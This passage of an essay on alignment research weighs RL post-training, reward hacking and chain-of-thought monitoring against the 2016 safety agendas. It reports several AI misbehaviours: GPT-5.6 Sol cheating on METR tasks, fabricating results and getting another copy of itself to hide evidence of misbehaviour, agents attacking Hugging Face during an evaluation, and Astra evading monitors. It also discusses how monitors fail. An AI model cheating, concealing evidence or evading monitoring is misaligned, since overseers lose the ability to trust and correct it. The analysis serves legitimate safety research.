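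Some later results are consistent with this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 19, which led the developers to cancel a longer training run. They caution that they did not test recipes with many more steps and a broader range of tasks. The same caution applies to Yue and colleagues, because the 450 steps in the table used fewer than a tenth as many answers as DeepSeek's training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed which answers a model gave but not how the network represented arithmetic errors.

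Other researchers think RL can build something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates complex abilities by improving the simple steps that make them up. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. The model arguably has the ability already, but succeeds too rarely for anyone to use it. If RL raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 12% of the time.

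The strongest evidence that RL adds ability comes from agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it with RL on 200 questions. Some test questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 81. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed on one that the base model solved, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence that RL adds more than imitation is firmer. A model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the test questions, including just one that the RL-trained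 model did not solve. The RL-trained model solved nine that this model did not.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar advantage on four sets of tasks, including programming and database queries. RL-trained agents beat their base models even when both had many attempts, but the advantage shrank or reversed when the agents could take only a few turns. To explain this, they put both models in the same situations and scored their next actions. In a programming task, the RL-trained model did better in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% when a mistake had been inserted just beforehand. It had mainly become better at recovering from errors and continuing the task, using actions that were also plausible under the base model.

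This finding bears on the different-purpose explanation. Barnett and Gillen argued that an AI doing original science would pursue goals because it would have to overcome new obstacles. Recovering from errors partway through a task is a modest form of that skill. The base model already had much of it, and RL improved it. When both models started from the same mistakes in the programming task, the base model succeeded 22.9% of the time and the RL-trained model 38.5%.

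*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that RL can help create abilities, but attributes much of this to the search, interaction and new information that come with it. That fits the evidence fairly well. On single questions, RL seems mostly to make a model reliable at what pretraining had made possible. When a model uses tools over many turns, RL probably adds practical abilities, though the experiments so far use far smaller models than the leading developers train.

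### How much computation goes into RL

R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 hours on H800 graphics processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that processors reach 5–20% of their peak speed during RL. On that assumption, RL took 0.5–2% as much computation as pretraining, a share close to InstructGPT's. (The comparison uses the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the 37 billion parameters that the base model uses for each token.)

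RL's share of training computation has probably grown a good deal since then, but the evidence is poor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports a disclosure by the programming software company Cursor that RL for its Composer 1.5 model used more computation than pretraining the base model. The post claims that the same is true of frontier laboratories, but one company's disclosure does not establish that. In the SemiAnalysis newsletter, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, most of the improvement from one to the next came after pretraining.

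Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). But its workload reflects demand for data services, and pretraining on web text needs few of those.

Epoch AI calls the data on scaling RL "thin". RL could plausibly account for anywhere from a tenth to well over half of the training computation for the leading models of 2026, and outsiders have little basis for a narrower range. Even knowing the share would not settle how much each stage contributes. RL raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold with a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, but without pretraining the model would have produced almost no right answers to learn from.

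### Cheating by current agents

DeepSeek ran into the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems* had warned about when training R1 with a learned reward model for helpfulness. During training, the reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and relied on programs to check answers to the reasoning tasks.

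A program that checks answers can be fooled too. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

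METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, but the result depends heavily on the scoring method.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

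METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR says that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but that this did not change its conclusions.

Cheating in a test is also not quite the same as reward hacking, because the model earns no reward during the test. METR did not trace the behaviour to RL, but RL probably contributed, since training that rewards any answer that passes a check also rewards tricks that pass it. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation. In August 2026 OpenAI also reported that, during an evaluation, its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

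### Today's agents and the 2016 picture

The table compares four features of current agents with what the agendas described.

| Feature of today's agents | In the agendas | Did they have it right? |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from a vast body of text before they have a task | Absent | No |
| A user's instructions set the goal | Designers usually fix the objective in advance, though MIRI's "task-directed" AI comes closer | Partly |
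| Reward shapes their behaviour in training | Central to *Concrete Problems* and used in several of MIRI's examples | Yes |
| They work through long tasks with tools | Growing autonomy, mostly in robots, industrial control and games | Mostly |

The agendas were also right about several problems, most clearly reward hacking. Scalable oversight is another, because DeepSeek had dependable rewards only for tasks with checkable answers and says such rewards are difficult to construct for tasks like writing.

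Side effects may also matter again. As Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on programming tasks, its reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33 while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.10. An agent that has learned to make mistakes and fix them later is poorly suited to work where mistakes can't be undone, such as financial transactions. Amodei and colleagues described much the same fault in their example of a robot that breaks a vase.

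The row on instructions leaves out an important difference. In the 2016 picture, the designer writes an objective and the agent pursues it, so the main danger is that the objective is wrong. Today a user states a goal in words to a model that developers have already trained to pass checks. Even when the instructions are clear, the model may do whatever would have passed a check in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used strategies that a task had ruled out, which can happen even if the task is well specified.

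### What the return of RL proves

The return of reward-trained agents does not show that the route the agendas expected would have worked, even though a defender can say that AI arrived where they expected after a detour through text prediction. In 2016, someone who used the agendas to predict how general agents would be developed would have looked to RL in games and simulated worlds. Yue and colleagues' account of why RL needs a pretrained model suggests that this route would have been much slower, at least for agents that work with language and code. Text predictors were also the most capable general systems for several years, so knowing that RL would become important again in 2025 would have given little help to researchers who wanted to study the AI of 2021.

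Another objection is that agents built on a pretrained model may fail differently from agents that learned everything from reward. Current agents write out reasoning that people can often read, which a program that learned Atari from scratch does not do. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and approved of OpenAI's choice not to train against it, a decision that reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's researchers also produced emergent misalignment with RL, which suggests that the characters a model has learned from text may affect what reward does to it.

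Pretraining can also make failures harder to detect. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model pretrained on a lot of text about tests, monitoring and deception probably needs little RL to learn such behaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but said it could become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Soares and Fallenstein expected an advanced agent to have reasons to deceive its operators, but did not consider that it might learn how to do so from ordinary text, long before it became superintelligent.

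The return of reward-trained agents only partly supports the different-purpose explanation. Reward hacking has become serious in systems that developers train with reward, so it cannot show that reward hacking is independent of training method. The evidence better supports Branwen's prediction that owners of a useful predictor would gain by turning it into an agent. Someone in 2016 could have accepted that prediction and still wanted to know what the predictor would be like before anyone turned it into an agent.

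## Doing alignment research that survives a change of training method

Alignment researchers now face much the same choice as the people who wrote the three agendas. Most current work assumes that advanced AI will be a language model that developers pretrain on human text and then train further with RL. Nobody knows how long that will remain true. Researchers can look for problems that do not depend on the training method, learn as much as possible from the current method, or spread their effort over several methods.

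### Problems stated without a training method

The 2014 agenda looked for problems of this kind. MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* gives an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and acts to maximize its expected score. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Pouring in more water might raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the score has no penalty for flooding the workshop, so the broom keeps pouring. The argument doesn't depend on how the broom was built, so a new training method cannot make it obsolete.

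But the argument also doesn't show how often real systems behave like the broom. A language model learns from its training text that people dislike floods, but it might still flood the workshop if its developers trained it to pass an automatic check of the water level. Only experiments on particular systems can show how likely that is, and a researcher who never runs any may not notice when a problem gets easier or changes form.

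Thinking beyond current systems can still give researchers a standard for judging solutions. Taylor and colleagues wrote in MIRI's second agenda that a solution has to work for systems much more capable than today's. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only while the system doesn't know a fact it could discover or can't think of a particular strategy. Researchers can apply this standard to work on current models without knowing how developers will train later ones.

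### Working on existing techniques

In November 2016 Paul Christiano made the case for working on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. His argument is conditional:

1. There is a reasonable chance, which he put at more than 10%, that AGI will be prosaic.
2. If it is, developers will have no ready way to align it, and building it won't teach them much about how to do so.
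3. Researchers can start now, because existing systems give them something concrete to work with.
4. AGI that needs no new ideas will probably come sooner. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as it does if AGI arrives later.

Preparing for prosaic AGI can deserve a lot of effort even if it is unlikely. If prosaic AGI had a 10% chance and always came early, every other kind came late, and early cases counted ten times as much as late ones, it would deserve slightly more weight than all the others together (0.1 × 10 compared with 0.9 × 1).

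Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details of future systems. Suppose three designs are possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Researchers who work only on the most likely design have a 50% chance of being right, so knowing the answer in advance could at most double the expected value of their work. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. The limit applies only to expected value, and researchers who pick the wrong design may achieve almost nothing.

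Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem. He added that if they were right, it would be important to find out, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

The main advantage of this strategy is that researchers can test their results, but they still have to choose a technique. Text prediction and RL on games both existed in 2016, so a researcher could have followed Christiano's advice without ever studying a language model.

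### Spreading effort

A field can also support work on several methods at once. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about funding, expected the money to go to topics outside the usual research paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. MIRI spread its effort in 2016 by assigning half of its team to machine learning. But spreading effort helps only if it covers the method that eventually prevails, and both of MIRI's agendas left out large text predictors.

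The choice between projects depends on how likely the present training method is to last. Suppose, for illustration, that project A is worth 10 if the method lasts and nothing if it does not, while project B is worth 4 either way. If *p* is the chance that the method lasts, A is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than B only if *p* is above 40%.

Now suppose A also teaches lessons worth *c* if the method changes. A is then better when

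$$10p + c(1-p) > 4, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{4-c}{10-c}$$

| Value of A's lessons after a change (*c*) | A is better if the chance that the method lasts is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 14% |

If *c* is 4 or more, A is at least as good as B whatever happens. Learning from human preferences was a project of this kind, because researchers developed it on robots and games and it worked even better on language models. Researchers can't easily know *c* in advance, but they can raise it by recording both why a technique works and how well it scores.

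Splitting the effort between the projects is often better than putting it all into one. Suppose the value of each project grows with the square root of the effort, so half the effort achieves about 71% of the value. With *c* at zero, an even split is worth 7.1*p* + 2.8, which is more than either project alone for any *p* between 17% and 97%. A single researcher may gain too much from specialising for this to apply, but a whole field probably has diminishing returns.

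### Testing an agenda's assumptions

To find out how much an agenda depends on the current training method, researchers can list what it assumes about the training data, the training objective, the network architecture, and how people deploy the system. They can then drop each assumption in turn and ask which problems remain and which solutions still work. This requires no experiments, and a group could have done it in 2016.

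Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good current agenda to try it on. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that this text gives safety researchers a new but fragile opportunity. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper proposed that an automated monitor read the text and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack", which models have sometimes written before exploiting a flaw in a test. Developers could then block the action or examine it.

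Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. First, models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this tendency may not last. Second, hard problems require a transformer to write down its reasoning. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back in.

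The table applies the four-part test.

| | What the agenda assumes | What may happen if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model learned from human text, so it uses words roughly as people do | People cannot understand its reasoning |
| Objective | Training rewards the final answer, not the look of the reasoning | The reasoning comes to look acceptable without reflecting how the model decides |
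| Architecture | The network has to write down long reasoning | Much of the reasoning never appears as text |
| Deployment | Developers run a monitor, and the most harmful actions need long reasoning | Harmful actions that need little reasoning pass unnoticed |

The assumption about the objective is especially fragile. Rewarding only the final answer avoids pressure on the reasoning to look good, but it also removes the human examples and ratings that kept the reasoning close to ordinary English. Earlier experiments suggest that with enough such training, the reasoning can drift away from readable language.

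The monitor depends on all four assumptions, but the problem it addresses, detecting harmful intentions before a system acts on them, depends on none of them. Some of the research questions would also remain without those assumptions, such as how accurate a monitor must be before developers can rely on it and how to test one against a system trying to avoid it. These questions apply equally to a monitor that reads a network's internal activity.

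Chain-of-thought monitoring also fails the standard that Taylor and colleagues set in 2016, because it depends partly on the model being unable to control what its reasoning reveals. Korbak and colleagues would probably accept this, since they recommend monitoring only as an additional layer of safety. They want developers to measure how monitorable each model is, publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a low-effort way to do part of this, in which a language model grades whether the reasoning is legible and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer.

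### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Developers came to rely more heavily on this kind of monitoring just as it became less reliable. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, 2026).

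OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

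OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This is encouraging, but a fall in monitorability makes such counts harder to interpret. If the system that raises the flags relies partly on the chain of thought, there could be fewer flags partly because it missed more misbehaviour.

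The architecture changed too. According to Kahn, part of Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but people cannot read the intermediate steps. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much the looping contributed to the decline.

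Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. A standard could make readable reasoning last longer, but companies would have to give up some computational efficiency to follow it.

### Forecasts of another change

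Some prominent researchers expect much larger changes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

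Silver and Sutton also expect rewards to come from measurable effects. For example, a user might ask a health assistant to improve their fitness, and a network would turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The reward would change over time depending on how satisfied the user was. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than in human language.

If they are right, chain-of-thought monitoring's assumption about data would no longer hold, and its assumption about architecture might not either. Reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration would become more important, because the agent would learn by trying things out on real people over months or years. The 2016 agendas would fit such an agent better than they fit GPT-3.

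Silver has started a company to pursue this approach. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the company's goal as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin wrote the announcement and work for Sequoia, an investor in the company. It is evidence of what Silver intends to build, but not of whether it will work.

Steve Byrnes, the safety researcher who wrote about self-supervised learning in 2019, now expects language models to fall short of AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a fairly simple way of learning that researchers haven't discovered yet. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a small genome, yet the same design has let people farm, do science and build rockets. He guesses that AGI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away and that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train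 it.

Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think and act as if language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Many of them admit that the methods could change, he says, but answer every other question as if they won't. People now criticize the 2016 agendas for something similar. He also thinks that once a new method first looks impressive, reaching superintelligence may take no more than 30 person-years of research, which would leave little time to adapt safety methods designed for language models. He presents both figures as guesses. The brain shows that another way of learning exists, but not that people will find it soon or that it will need little computation.

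LeCun still expects the next advance to come from learning to predict the physical world. He left Meta to work on this at his company AMI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). His alternative, JEPA, learns to predict a compressed description of what comes next instead of every detail. This is meant to avoid the blurry predictions that held back his earlier work on video.

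Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out LeCun's comparison between a language model and a child. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes of visual information a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. Like his estimate for the cake, the comparison counts raw data, not how much a learner can gain from it. His point about results is stronger. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported his observation in Seoul in October that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

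LeCun's proposal, JEPA, would change less than the other two because it is also a form of self-supervised pretraining. Research on what a predictor learns from its data might still apply, though methods that rely on text would not.

### Why pretrained models may remain the base

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that developers have little reason to abandon language models while larger ones keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try the existing alternatives and give the best one the computing power they had built up for language models. He therefore thinks a new method would most likely start where language models stop improving.

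A new method could also build on the old one. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* told Byrnes that developers can combine nearly any method with imitation, and perhaps with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Another commenter, who had modelled part of the brain, expected AGI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Two of Silver and Sutton's examples fit this view. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero began as a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text.

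Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. If a method is *T* years old, its chance of lasting at least *t* more years is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

Transformers are nine years old. Judging only by their age, there is a 25% chance that something equally important will arrive within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This estimate ignores everything specific to AI, including how much money developers have invested in the current approach. A new method also might not replace pretraining, since RL became central without doing so. A fair estimate is that the leading systems of 2031 have about a 75% chance of still starting from large-scale pretraining on human text, though anything from 60% to 90% is defensible.

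Readable reasoning is less likely to last. Alexander dates the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning to 2024, so the same rule gives it only a 40% chance of lasting three more years. Project A stops being better than project B at exactly that probability. That estimate should be lower given the decline in Astra, but higher given the efforts to preserve readable reasoning. Research on reading a model's reasoning is still worth doing, especially if it produces useful results within a year or two. A longer project should include work on monitors that don't need the text, so that some of its results remain useful if models stop writing their reasoning down.
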